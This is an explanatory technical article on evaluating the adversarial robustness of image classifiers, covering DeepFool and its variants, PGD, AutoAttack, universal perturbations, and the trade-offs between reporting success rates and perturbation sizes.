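In a neural network, the surfaces between classes curve. DeepFool replaces the region of class c with a polyhedron built from the tangent approximations at the current input, moves to its nearest face, and builds a new polyhedron there. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compare this to sequential convex programming, in which an optimiser linearises the constraints of a problem at every step. Their formula for the polyhedron has x where the tangent approximation needs x − xᵢ, but the slip doesn't affect the algorithm, which runs as follows:

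1. Set x₀ = x and record the predicted class c.
2. Compute f′ₖ and w′ₖ at the current input xᵢ for every class k other than c.
3. Find the class l with the smallest |f′ₖ|/‖w′ₖ‖.
4. Take the step rᵢ = |f′ₗ| w′ₗ / ‖w′ₗ‖², so that xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + rᵢ.
5. If the network still predicts c, go back to step 2. Otherwise add up the steps and multiply the sum by 1.02.

The choice of rival starts afresh each time, so successive steps can head for different classes. The comparison always uses the original class c.

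Each DeepFool step takes one forward pass to get the logits and one backward pass per class to get the gradients. That is 11 queries with ten classes and 1,001 with ImageNet's thousand classes, while the entire fast gradient sign method takes two. However, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool typically changed the predicted class in fewer than three steps.

### What the code does differently

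Published implementations use fewer queries and specify some details that the paper does not. *deepfool.py*, a third-party version for the neural-network library PyTorch, considers only the ten classes with the highest logits on the original image and runs for at most 50 steps. It runs the network twice at the start, and each step then takes one forward pass and ten backward passes, so a two-step attack on an ImageNet classifier takes 24 queries instead of about 2,000.

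This saving is risky because the nearest class may not be among those with the highest logits. If the code kept only the top two classes in the worked example, it would compare class 1 with class 3 and skip class 2, making the perturbation about 2.5 times as long as necessary. How often the nearest class lies outside the top ten depends on the network.

The two versions also differ on when to apply the extra 2%. The paper's version applies it after the loop, but a loop that only approaches the boundary would never end. The code applies the 2% to the running total at every step and checks the label at the resulting point. It also adds 0.0001 to the length of each step so that the steps can't shrink to zero. On the circle, the code's version crosses the boundary after four steps with a perturbation of length 0.6001, whereas converging first and then adding the 2% gives 0.612. Adding the 2%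 after convergence slightly but systematically overestimates the minimal distance.

When *deepfool.py* runs out of steps, it returns the perturbation accumulated so far, whether or not the label has changed. Anyone who averages the returned lengths has to run the classifier on the altered images first, because a perturbation's length is an upper bound on the minimal distance only if the perturbation changes the label. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) used DeepFool to track how far images were from the boundary during training, and counted only successful perturbations. When the attack failed, they added Gaussian noise to the image and tried again until it succeeded.

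DeepFool implementations differ, so two papers that report distances "found by DeepFool" may have measured different things. CleverHans has the same default limits as *deepfool.py*, ten classes and 50 steps, but it clips the altered image to the valid pixel range. The version in the ARES library, thu-ml's *Source code for ares.attack.deepfool*, measures perturbations in ℓ∞ by default and considers every class, which is practical only when there are few of them. It also takes the true label as an input and returns a misclassified image unaltered, so that image's distance is zero. *deepfool.py* takes no true label, so for a misclassified image it would search for the nearest change of predicted class, even if the new class is the correct one.

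The size of DeepFool's steps can also depend heavily on which scores it linearises. *deepfool.py* specifies the values before softmax, while Mickisch and colleagues describe the method as linearising class probabilities, which have the same decision boundary. Take two classes with linear logits, and let g be the leading class's logit minus the other's. A step based on the logits reduces g to exactly zero. The difference between the two probabilities is tanh(g/2), which is almost flat when the classifier is confident, and a step based on it reduces g by sinh(g). When g is 1, that step is 18% too long. When g is 5, it is almost 15 times as long as needed, and DeepFool returns the result because it stops once it crosses the boundary.

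### Other norms

The same reasoning, with Hölder's inequality in place of Cauchy–Schwarz, gives a step for any ℓp norm. The dual norm of a vector w is the largest value of w·r over all perturbations r of size at most 1, which is the most that such a perturbation can change a linear score with weights w. The dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so ℓ2 is its own dual, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other.

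Hölder's inequality states that |w·r| ≤ ‖w‖q ‖r‖p. To close a gap of |f′ₖ|, a perturbation must satisfy w′ₖ·r = |f′ₖ|, so its size is at least |f′ₖ|/‖w′ₖ‖q. DeepFool picks the class l for which this distance is smallest. The two sides of Hölder's inequality are equal when each entry of r has the same sign as the matching entry of w′ₗ and a magnitude proportional to that entry's magnitude raised to the power q − 1. Scaling such a vector to close the gap gives the step

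r = (|f′ₗ| / ‖w′ₗ‖q^q) · |w′ₗ|^(q−1) · sign(w′ₗ)

where the powers and signs apply to each entry separately. Multiplying each entry of r by the matching entry of w′ₗ and adding up the products gives |f′ₗ|, which confirms that the step closes the gap. Setting p = q = 2 recovers the original step.

Under ℓ∞, q is 1, and the step becomes |f′ₗ| sign(w′ₗ)/‖w′ₗ‖₁. In the worked example, the distance to class 2 is 2/(3 + 4) = 2/7, and the distance to class 3 is still 1. The step is (2/7, 2/7), or about 0.286 in each coordinate, and 3 × 2/7 + 4 × 2/7 = 2 closes the gap. Each perturbation is the smaller one under its own norm:

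| Step to class 2 | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 step, (0.24, 0.32) | 0.400 | 0.320 |
| ℓ∞ step, (0.286, 0.286) | 0.404 | 0.286 |

The ℓ∞ step resembles the fast gradient sign method, since it moves every pixel with a nonzero weight by the same amount. DeepFool computes that amount from the logit gap, while the fast gradient sign method requires the user to choose it as ε.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state their general formula for p ≥ 1, but q = p/(p − 1) is undefined at p = 1. As p approaches 1, the step puts the whole change on the input value with the largest weight, which gives (0, 0.5) in the example. On a real image, this would often push one pixel far outside its valid range, so the ℓ1 version is of little use without a limit on pixel values.

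The choice of norm can also change which class is nearest. Suppose that two MNIST classes, A and B, each score 1 below the predicted class. The gradient difference for A is 0.05 at each of the 784 pixels, while for B it is 2 at a single pixel and zero elsewhere. B is nearer under ℓ2, at a distance of 0.5 compared with 0.71 for A, but A is nearer under ℓ∞, at 0.026 compared with 0.5 for B.

The projection formula is older than adversarial examples. *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (Mangasarian, 1997) derived the projection of a point onto a plane under any norm and used it to train linear classifiers. Its method keeps the points fixed and chooses the plane that minimises the total distance to the misclassified points.

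### A greedy method

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concede that DeepFool is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation. Each step is the shortest one for the current approximation, but the algorithm doesn't minimize the length of their sum. If it moves towards one class and then switches to another, the sum still includes the movement towards the first class.

DeepFool also stops as soon as the answer changes, without checking whether a shorter perturbation in the same direction would also change it. If the input instead starts inside the circle, 0.1 from the centre, the score is −0.15 and the gradient has length 0.2, so the step is 0.75 long. This step carries the input far outside the circle, and DeepFool returns a perturbation of length 0.75 although the minimal distance is 0.3. A binary search along the line between the original input and the result would recover the 0.3 in this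 case, using a few more forward passes. At the exact centre, the gradient is zero and the formula gives no step.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues nevertheless considered DeepFool's perturbations good approximations of the smallest ones. Their evidence was that DeepFool found smaller perturbations than two earlier attacks, but this comparison does not show how far above the true minimum all three attacks' perturbations might be.

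### Aiming at a chosen class

DeepFool becomes a targeted attack if it approaches one chosen class instead of the nearest. Labib, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Targeted Class Manipulation*, call their version Enhanced Targeted DeepFool (ET DeepFool). It computes the logit gap and gradient difference only for the target class t, so the computation per step no longer grows with the number of classes. It continues until the network predicts t with at least the probability set by the user.

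That minimum changes what the attack measures. In one example from Labib and colleagues, ordinary DeepFool changed the network's label from "goose" to "albatross" by altering the image by 0.23%. The network gave "albatross" a probability of 48.57% and "goose" 48.51%. ET DeepFool changed the label of the same image to "mongoose" with a probability of 95.10%, but altered the image by 1.57%. The larger alteration is due partly to the more distant class and partly to the required confidence, and the example doesn't show how much each contributed.

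The confidence comes from the absolute value in the step formula. Once the target class's logit exceeds the original class's, |f′ₜ| is the gap between them, and the next step widens the gap instead of closing it. With linear logits, each further step doubles the gap.

ET DeepFool can fail even on a linear classifier, because it compares the target only with the original class. In the worked example with target class 3, the first step is (1, 0), which brings class 3 level with class 1 but leaves class 2 ahead of both by 1. Moving further in the same direction raises class 2 three times as fast as class 3, so the attack never succeeds. But the perturbation (1, −0.25), with a length of 1.03, brings all three classes level, and the slightly longer (1.01, −0.27) puts class 3 ahead of the other two.

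Gajjar and colleagues published an earlier Targeted DeepFool in 2022. According to Labib and colleagues, its recursive version handles searches that get stuck by restarting the procedure from the altered image after a set number of failed steps. Labib and colleagues still criticise the method for its relatively low success rate.

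## Success rate under a fixed budget, and why it does not suit an unbounded attack

DeepFool returns a perturbation size for each image, but most published robustness figures are success rates of bounded attacks at a fixed budget ε.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard bounded attack. In the ℓ∞ version that Mądry and colleagues used, one step is

xᵢ₊₁ = Π(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵢ, y)))

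Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. The attack runs as follows:

1. Add a random perturbation no larger than ε to the image.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Move any value that is now more than ε from its original back to that limit, and clip values to the valid pixel range.
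5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and a step size of 2 on the pixel scale from 0 to 255. A pixel with an original value of 100 must therefore stay between 92 and 108. If the attack starts it at 103 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection reduces to 108. The ℓ2 version steps along the gradient itself and shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε. With ε = 0.5, the perturbation (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.3, 0.4).

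In this form, PGD keeps raising the loss after the model's answer changes, so its perturbations tend to use most of the budget. Their average size mostly reflects the ε that the user chose, so the useful result is the number of successes.

That number depends on how many steps and random starts the attack uses. Against one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Mądry and colleagues measured accuracies of 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. On MNIST, going from 40 steps and one random start to 100 steps and 20 random starts lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. Because the final losses were close together, without extreme outliers, they conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not find points with much higher loss.

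### AutoAttack

PGD can still miss many adversarial examples. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attribute this to two of its usual settings, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

Cross-entropy depends on the scale of the logits, which can make PGD fail. Multiplying every logit by 10 leaves all predictions unchanged. But if the logits are 2.0, 1.5 and −1.0 and the first class is correct, this multiplication reduces the cross-entropy from 0.50 to 0.007 and also shrinks the gradient. With large enough logits, the computer rounds the gradient to zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

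Croce and Hein propose the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss instead. It takes the correct class's lead over its best rival, divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, and changes the sign. In the example it is −0.5/3.0 = −0.17 at either scale. On a CIFAR-10 network that classified 81.3% of unaltered images correctly, their attack reduced accuracy only to 79.7% with cross-entropy, but to 41.2% with a targeted form of the DLR loss.

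Auto-PGD (APGD) is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. The user chooses only the number of steps.

AutoAttack combines four attacks, with the same settings for every network:

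- APGD with the cross-entropy loss runs for 100 steps.
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss runs for 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) runs for 100 steps towards each of the same nine classes. FAB is a minimum-norm attack, so its result counts as a success only if it fits within the budget.
- Square Attack is a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps the useful ones, for up to 5,000 queries.

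As Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain in *RobustBench* (2020), each attack runs only on the images that survived the ones before it. An image counts as correctly classified under attack only if all four fail on it. The table gives Croce and Hein's results for three networks that Engstrom and colleagues published in 2019:

| Accuracy under | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | ImageNet, ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 |
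|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.0% | 90.8% | 63.4% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 51.7% | 69.6% | 31.0% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 49.3% | 69.2% | 27.7% |
| FAB | 49.8% | 69.5% | 28.4% |
| Square Attack | 58.1% | 80.9% | 46.8% |
| All four | 49.3% | 69.2% | 27.6% |

Square Attack is the weakest of the four here, but it was the strongest, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks. Combining different attacks protects against this kind of variation. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defences, and all but one had a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 networks, it was lower by more than 10 percentage points.

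### Success rate and robust accuracy

*AttackBench* defines the success rate of an attack at budget ε as

ASR(ε) = (number of test inputs with d(x) ≤ ε) / (number of test inputs)

where d(x) is the size of the perturbation with which the attack made the classifier give a wrong answer on x. If the answer was already wrong, d(x) is zero, and if the attack failed, d(x) is infinite. Robust accuracy is 1 − ASR(ε), the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right. At ε = 0 it equals ordinary accuracy.

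The first network in the table has a robust accuracy of 49.25% before rounding, so ASR(8/255) is 50.75%. That includes the 12.97% of images that the network misclassifies without any attack. Some papers count only images that the classifier originally got right, which makes the success rate 37.78/87.03, or 43.4%. Success rates from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same convention.

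Since a real attack can miss perturbations that work, the robust accuracy it gives is an upper bound on the true value.

### The usual budgets

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes it as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. Its budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2, and its ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet is 4/255.

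Croce and colleagues took these values from earlier papers, reasoning that a change within the budget should leave the true label unchanged. The budgets are therefore small and differ between datasets. According to Carlini and colleagues, people can often still read an MNIST digit under ℓ∞ noise of 0.3, but noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. The CIFAR-10 budget is well below that level, at 8/255, or about 0.031.

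The need to preserve the label doesn't explain the exact budgets, because 6/255 or 10/255 would presumably also preserve it. The two CIFAR-10 budgets also allow very different amounts of change. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

RobustBench excludes classifiers that AutoAttack cannot test reliably, such as those with zero gradients or random outputs. It also flags a result when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have run. Square Attack is a black-box attack and has less information, so if it does better, the gradients are probably misleading. Croce and colleagues introduced the flag because of one network with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and they reduced it to 7.4% by running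 Square Attack from 30 random starts.

### The argument for reporting size

For an attack with no size limit, the case against using the success rate goes like this:

1. If an attack can make a change of any size, it can change the classifier's answer on almost any image.
2. Its success rate is therefore close to 100% against fragile and robust classifiers alike.
3. What differs between classifiers is how large a change the attack needed.
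4. The size of the change is therefore the result to report.

Carlini and colleagues make the same recommendation, and consider the mean or median distance the most useful single number for an unbounded attack. The argument also applies to comparing attacks. A crude attack that replaces each MNIST digit with the most similar picture of a different digit would succeed almost every time against an accurate classifier. Carlini and colleagues put the median ℓ2 size of that replacement at a little under 9, while the attack by Szegedy and colleagues needed only about 1.8 on one MNIST network. Both attacks have a success rate near 100%, so we can tell which is better only by comparing the sizes.

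Suppose two classifiers, P and Q, both classify the same five images correctly. A perfect attack needs perturbations of size 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7 to fool P, and 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 2.0 and 3.0 to fool Q.

| Budget | Success rate against P | Success rate against Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 60% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 60% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% |

With no limit, the success rate is the same for both classifiers. The mean distances, 0.38 for P and 1.26 for Q, show that Q is harder to fool.

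### Unbounded attacks sometimes fail

A perturbation that changes the answer exists whenever the classifier gives some other valid image a different label, but an attack may not find it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed that on some datasets the fast gradient sign method could not get every image misclassified, even with a very large ε. This method moves the image along a single straight line, which may never enter another class's region, or may pass into one and out again. DeepFool can also fail, for example where the gradient is zero.

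These failures can make the average perturbation size misleading. Suppose an attack on classifier Q finds the three smallest perturbations but fails on the other two images. The mean over its successes is 0.43, much lower than the 1.26 of a perfect attack, so the weaker attack looks better. Counting each failure as an infinite distance avoids this. The mean is then infinite, but the median is still 0.5. A paper that reports an average size therefore also has to report the attack's success rate, even if it is usually close to 100%.

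Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues faced a related problem when they compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method, which needs its perturbation size, ε, set in advance. They set ε to the smallest value at which 90% of the images were misclassified. Every image then received a perturbation of that size, including the many for which a smaller one would have been enough. This puts the fast gradient sign method at a disadvantage, since DeepFool fits its perturbation to each image.

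### Applying a limit afterwards

The argument rules out only a success rate with no limit on perturbation size. Once a minimum-norm attack has returned its distances, anyone can choose an ε and count the distances at or below it. Carlini and colleagues accept this as an alternative to reporting size, provided the paper states the threshold. Sorting the distances gives the success rate at every budget. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Roli and colleagues consider minimum-norm attacks better suited to evaluating robustness because one run covers all budgets. A bounded attack must run again for each new budget, or use a binary search over budgets for each image.

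A success rate at one budget also doesn't show the rate at other budgets. P and Q have the same success rate at 0.5, although P is much easier to fool at 0.3 and 1.0. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) warns that an attack may do well at one ε and badly at others.

The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 keeps most of its accuracy up to that budget and loses it abruptly just beyond. A test at exactly 0.3 would miss the drop. Scionis and colleagues add that the ranking of two defences can reverse as ε changes, which is one reason to compare whole curves.

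### The case for a fixed budget

A fixed budget makes claims about a defence testable. Carlini and colleagues want every defence to come with a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. If researchers claim that a defence resists ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, one successful change of size 1.4 on an image it was meant to protect counts against the claim, while a change of size 3 does not. Without a limit, someone could refute any such claim by turning the image into a picture of something else.

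The mean distance can also increase because of improvements that don't matter for the stated threat. If the distance for classifier Q's most robust image rose from 3.0 to 6.0, the mean would rise from 1.26 to 1.86, but nothing would change for an attacker limited to 0.5.

Fixed budgets also reduce the computation needed to compare defences. AutoAttack can stop working on an image after one success, whereas a minimum-norm attack has to keep searching for a smaller perturbation. Each defence gets a single score, and by 2021 RobustBench had published more than 120 evaluations using fixed budgets.

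A bounded attack can also use all its computation to search for a wrong answer within ε, without trying to shrink the perturbation. In Croce and Hein's tests at 8/255, APGD with the targeted DLR loss found a lower robust accuracy than FAB on 20 of 25 CIFAR-10 networks, though the typical gap on those 20 was only about half a percentage point. This is modest evidence for specialising in one budget, since the two attacks also differ in other ways. Combining several minimum-norm attacks can make up the difference. The combinations that Scionis and colleagues assembled matched or beat AutoAttack on most of the defences they tested.

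The gap is much larger for classifiers with random outputs. FAB returns points on or very near the decision boundary, where a slight variation in the classifier can restore the correct answer. On one randomized CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy was 63.1% under FAB and 11.7% under APGD with cross-entropy. Biggio and colleagues had rejected using the smallest change that causes a misclassification for a similar reason in 2013.

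### Success without a limit as a check on the attack

The success rate of an attack with no perturbation limit provides little information about the classifier, but it can help detect a faulty attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that an attack reaches 100% success when run without a limit. If it does not, they conclude that it was applied incorrectly. A plot of success rate against budget should therefore extend to a budget large enough for the curve to reach 100%. The curve should also never fall as the budget grows, because every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one.

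A known limit can show that a reported result is impossible. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same grey, so with ten equally common classes, robust accuracy at that budget cannot exceed 10%. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. The figure was that high because the paper tested its defence only with the fast gradient sign method, which is a weak attack.

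Passing the check is weak evidence that an attack is good, because even replacing each digit with a picture of another digit would pass it almost perfectly.

### One perturbation for every image

A fixed budget is the natural choice when a single perturbation has to work on many images. DeepFool's authors studied this problem with Omar Fawzi. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single vector v that changes a network's answer on most photographs. They set two conditions:

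- The size ‖v‖p is at most a chosen limit ξ.
- The predicted class of x + v differs from that of x for at least a share 1 − δ of images.

The vector v has the same size on every image, so there are no per-image sizes to average. Only success varies between images, and the fooling rate measures it as the share of images on which v changes the prediction. This is not quite the same as ASR(ε), because it also counts changed predictions on images the model had already misclassified.

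DeepFool can serve as a step in a bounded search for a universal perturbation, a single v that changes the predictions on most images. The algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images. If v already changes the prediction on an image x, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise, DeepFool finds a small extra perturbation that takes x + v across the decision boundary. The algorithm adds this to v and, if the sum is larger than ξ, projects it back to size ξ. It repeats the pass until the fooling rate on the training images reaches the target. The algorithm is meant to find a universal perturbation that is small enough, not the smallest one.

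They chose limits that would make the change almost invisible. With pixel values from 0 to 255, these were 2,000 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞, or about 4% of the average image's norm in each case. Using 10,000 training images, they computed a separate vector for each network and norm, then measured the fooling rate on 50,000 other images:

| Network | Fooling rate, ℓ2 limit of 2,000 | Fooling rate, ℓ∞ limit of 10 |
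|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

These rates are informative because the size is fixed and none of them is close to 100%. We can also compare them directly with the rates for other vectors of the same length. On CaffeNet, random vectors with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 changed only 10% of predictions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that a random vector would have to be about ten times longer to change the prediction on most images.

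They also used the fixed limit to test a defence. They trained VGG-F for five more passes through the data, adding universal perturbations to about half the images, and then computed a new vector for the retrained network under the same ℓ∞ limit of 10. The fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%. When they repeated the procedure, the rate rose to 80.0%.

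## Perturbation size divided by input size

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not report the sizes of DeepFool's perturbations directly. They divided each size by the size of the image and averaged the results. Their measure of a classifier's robustness is

ρ_adv = E[Δ(x) / ‖x‖₂]

where E stands for the average over all the images that the classifier might receive. Nobody can compute that average or the true minimal distances, so in their experiments they used the length of DeepFool's perturbation, r̂(x), and averaged over a test set D:

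ρ̂_adv = (1/|D|) Σ ‖r̂(x)‖₂ / ‖x‖₂

The ℓ∞ version divides the largest change to any pixel value by the largest pixel value, ‖r̂(x)‖∞ / ‖x‖∞. For example, the four-pixel image (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2) has an ℓ2 norm of 1. Changing every value by 0.06 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.12, so the ℓ2 ratio is 12%. The ℓ∞ ratio is 0.06/0.8, or 7.5%.

### What the division achieves

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not explain why they divide by the norm of the input, but one clear advantage is that the ratio has no units. Rescaling pixel values from between 0 and 1 to between 0 and 255 multiplies both norms by 255 and leaves the ratio unchanged.

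The ratio also stays the same when someone enlarges the images. Suppose we replace every pixel of a photograph with a 2 × 2 block of copies, and the classifier averages each block before classifying the image as before. The image now has four times as many values, so its ℓ2 norm doubles. The ℓ2 norm of the smallest successful perturbation also doubles, because the smallest change that shifts a block's average by a given amount shifts all four copies equally. An absolute distance would make the classifier look twice as robust, although its decisions have not changed.

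For some networks, the ratio also removes the effect of brightness. If a ReLU network has no bias terms, halving every pixel value halves every logit. The predicted class stays the same, and the minimal distance halves along with the image's norm. Most networks have bias terms, so this holds only roughly, if at all.

The ratio can still depend on image size. For a linear classifier with n random weights and no constant term, the distance from x to the boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖, the length of the part of x that lies along w. That length is typically about ‖x‖/√n, so the ratio is about 1/√n, which is 3.6% for an MNIST image, 1.8% for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.26% for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. If the typical pixel value stays the same, the absolute distance for this classifier doesn't depend on n, and the division introduces the dependence.

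Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove a similar result for two-class convolutional networks with random weights. With probability at least 95%, a single gradient step changes the network's answer. When most input values are well away from zero, that step's length is of order ‖x‖/√n, which they show is essentially the smallest possible. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, layer widths that don't grow too much, and smooth units, which rules out ReLUs. Because the networks are untrained, the result suggests how the ratio might scale with image size but doesn't predict its value for a trained classifier.

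### The results from 2015

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the ratio on six networks, two for each dataset. They trained the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks themselves and used existing ones for ImageNet, where they took the validation images as the test set. They compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method and with the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues. The table gives the average ℓ2 ratio and the time per image:

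| Network | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | L-BFGS attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 20%, 110 ms | 100%, 20 ms | 25%, over 4 s |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 11%, 50 ms | 39%, 10 ms | 12%, over 2 s |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 2.3%, 1,100 ms | 12%, 180 ms | 2.4%, over 50 s |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 3.0%, 220 ms | 13%, 50 ms | 3.9%, over 7 s |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 0.27%, 510 ms | 3.5%, 50 ms | not given |
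| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.19%, 800 ms | 4.7%, 80 ms | not given |

The ImageNet times come from a GPU and the others from a laptop without GPU acceleration, so only times in the same row are comparable.

The L-BFGS attack's perturbations were 4% to 30% larger than DeepFool's, and it took more than 30 times as long. The fast gradient sign method was four to ten times faster than DeepFool, but its perturbations were 3.5 to 5 times larger on the four small networks, 13 times larger on CaffeNet and 25 times larger on GoogLeNet. The comparison with L-BFGS is more useful because both it and DeepFool search for the smallest perturbation.

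Part of that gap comes from giving every image the same ε, chosen to fool the network on 90% of them. Suppose ten equally bright images need sign steps of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10. The 90% rule gives all ten a step of 0.09, but the average step would be 0.055 if each image received only what it needed. In this example, the rule alone makes the method look 1.6 times worse.

The choice of norm explains more of it. Changing every pixel equally is efficient under ℓ∞ but wasteful under ℓ2. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool and measured the ℓ∞ ratio, the gap on the four small networks narrowed:

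| Network | DeepFool, ℓ∞ | Fast gradient sign | Gap under ℓ∞ | Gap under ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.10 | 0.26 | 2.6 times | 5.0 times |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.8 times | 3.5 times |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.008 | 0.024 | 3.0 times | 5.2 times |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.015 | 0.028 | 1.9 times | 4.3 times |

DeepFool still wins on every network, but by a factor of two or three, and the 90% rule affects these figures as well.

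The first row of the ℓ2 results gives a ratio of 100% for the fast gradient sign method on an MNIST network. Erasing an MNIST digit to leave only black takes a perturbation exactly as large as the digit. The classifier gives the black image a single label, so erasing changes its answer on about nine digits in ten. If the ratio used raw pixel values, the fast gradient sign method did no better on this network, measured by ℓ2, than erasing the digit.

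The results for different datasets are harder to compare. DeepFool's ratio is about 100 times larger for LeNet on MNIST than for GoogLeNet on ImageNet. Multiplying each ratio by √n, to correct for the 1/√n scaling found in random networks, gives 5.6 and 3.1 for the MNIST networks, 1.3 and 1.7 for the CIFAR-10 networks, and about 1.0 and 0.7 for the ImageNet networks. The difference between LeNet on MNIST and GoogLeNet shrinks to about eightfold. The correction is crude because these are trained networks with different designs, but much of the apparent fragility of the ImageNet networks may come from the number of pixels.

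Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues summarise the ImageNet results by describing a perturbation "1000 smaller in magnitude than the original image" as sufficient to fool the networks. Their own averages are about 1/370 for CaffeNet and 1/530 for GoogLeNet. Some individual images may well need less than a thousandth, but as a description of the average the phrase exaggerates by a factor of two to three. (Their conclusion also mentions eight classifiers, while the tables list six.)

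### Testing the ratio

A bright photograph has an ℓ2 norm of 100 and a dark one has a norm of 50. The smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer has a norm of 1 for both. Dividing perturbation size by input size gives 1% for the bright photograph and 2% for the dark one, so the classifier looks twice as robust on the dark photograph even though both need a perturbation of the same size.

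This can reverse a comparison between two networks tested on the same images:

| | Distance, bright image | Distance, dark image | Mean distance | ρ_adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.50% |
| Second network | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.45% |

The second network is more robust by mean distance and the first by ρ_adv, because ρ_adv gives the dark image twice the weight. Dividing the mean distance by the mean norm, 75, avoids this disagreement and gives 1.33% for the first network and 1.47% for the second. When networks are tested on the same images, this ratio of means always ranks them in the same order as the mean distance, because the denominator is the same for every network. For the first network, the mean of the ratios is 1.50% and the ratio of the means is 1.33%, so a paper has to specify which one it reports.

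A more serious weakness is that the ratio depends on which colour counts as zero. MNIST digits are white on black, and a typical digit has an ℓ2 norm of about 9. If we invert the colours and add a step before the classifier that inverts them back, every decision and every minimal distance stays the same. But the typical norm rises to about 26, because most of each picture is now white. A ratio of 20% would fall to about 7%, even though the classifier is just as hard to fool.

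Preprocessing has a similar effect. Many image classifiers subtract the average colour of the training set before the first layer. This changes ‖x‖ but not the perturbation, because it shifts the original and the altered image by the same amount. If pixel values between 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.25, roughly as in ImageNet, the subtraction reduces a typical photograph's norm from about 200 to about 97, which doubles the ratio. An image that is uniformly the average colour has a norm of zero after the subtraction, so its ratio is undefined.

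The DeepFool paper calls x an image and does not mention any preprocessing. GoogLeNet's ratio of 0.19% corresponds to an ℓ2 length of about 0.38 if Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used raw pixel values, or about 0.18 if they subtracted the mean first. Readers can't convert a published ratio back into a distance unless they know how ‖x‖ was computed.

These problems matter less when researchers compare the same network before and after further training, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also did, because the images and preprocessing don't change. Dark images still count for more, however.

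### Budgets as a share of the image

Bounded attacks use absolute budgets, but we can convert a budget into a ratio for a particular image by dividing it by the image's norm. A grey image with every value at 0.5 is a convenient reference. Its ℓ2 norm is 0.5 × √n, where n is the number of values in the image. This gives 27.7 for a CIFAR-10 image and 194 for a 224 × 224 colour image.

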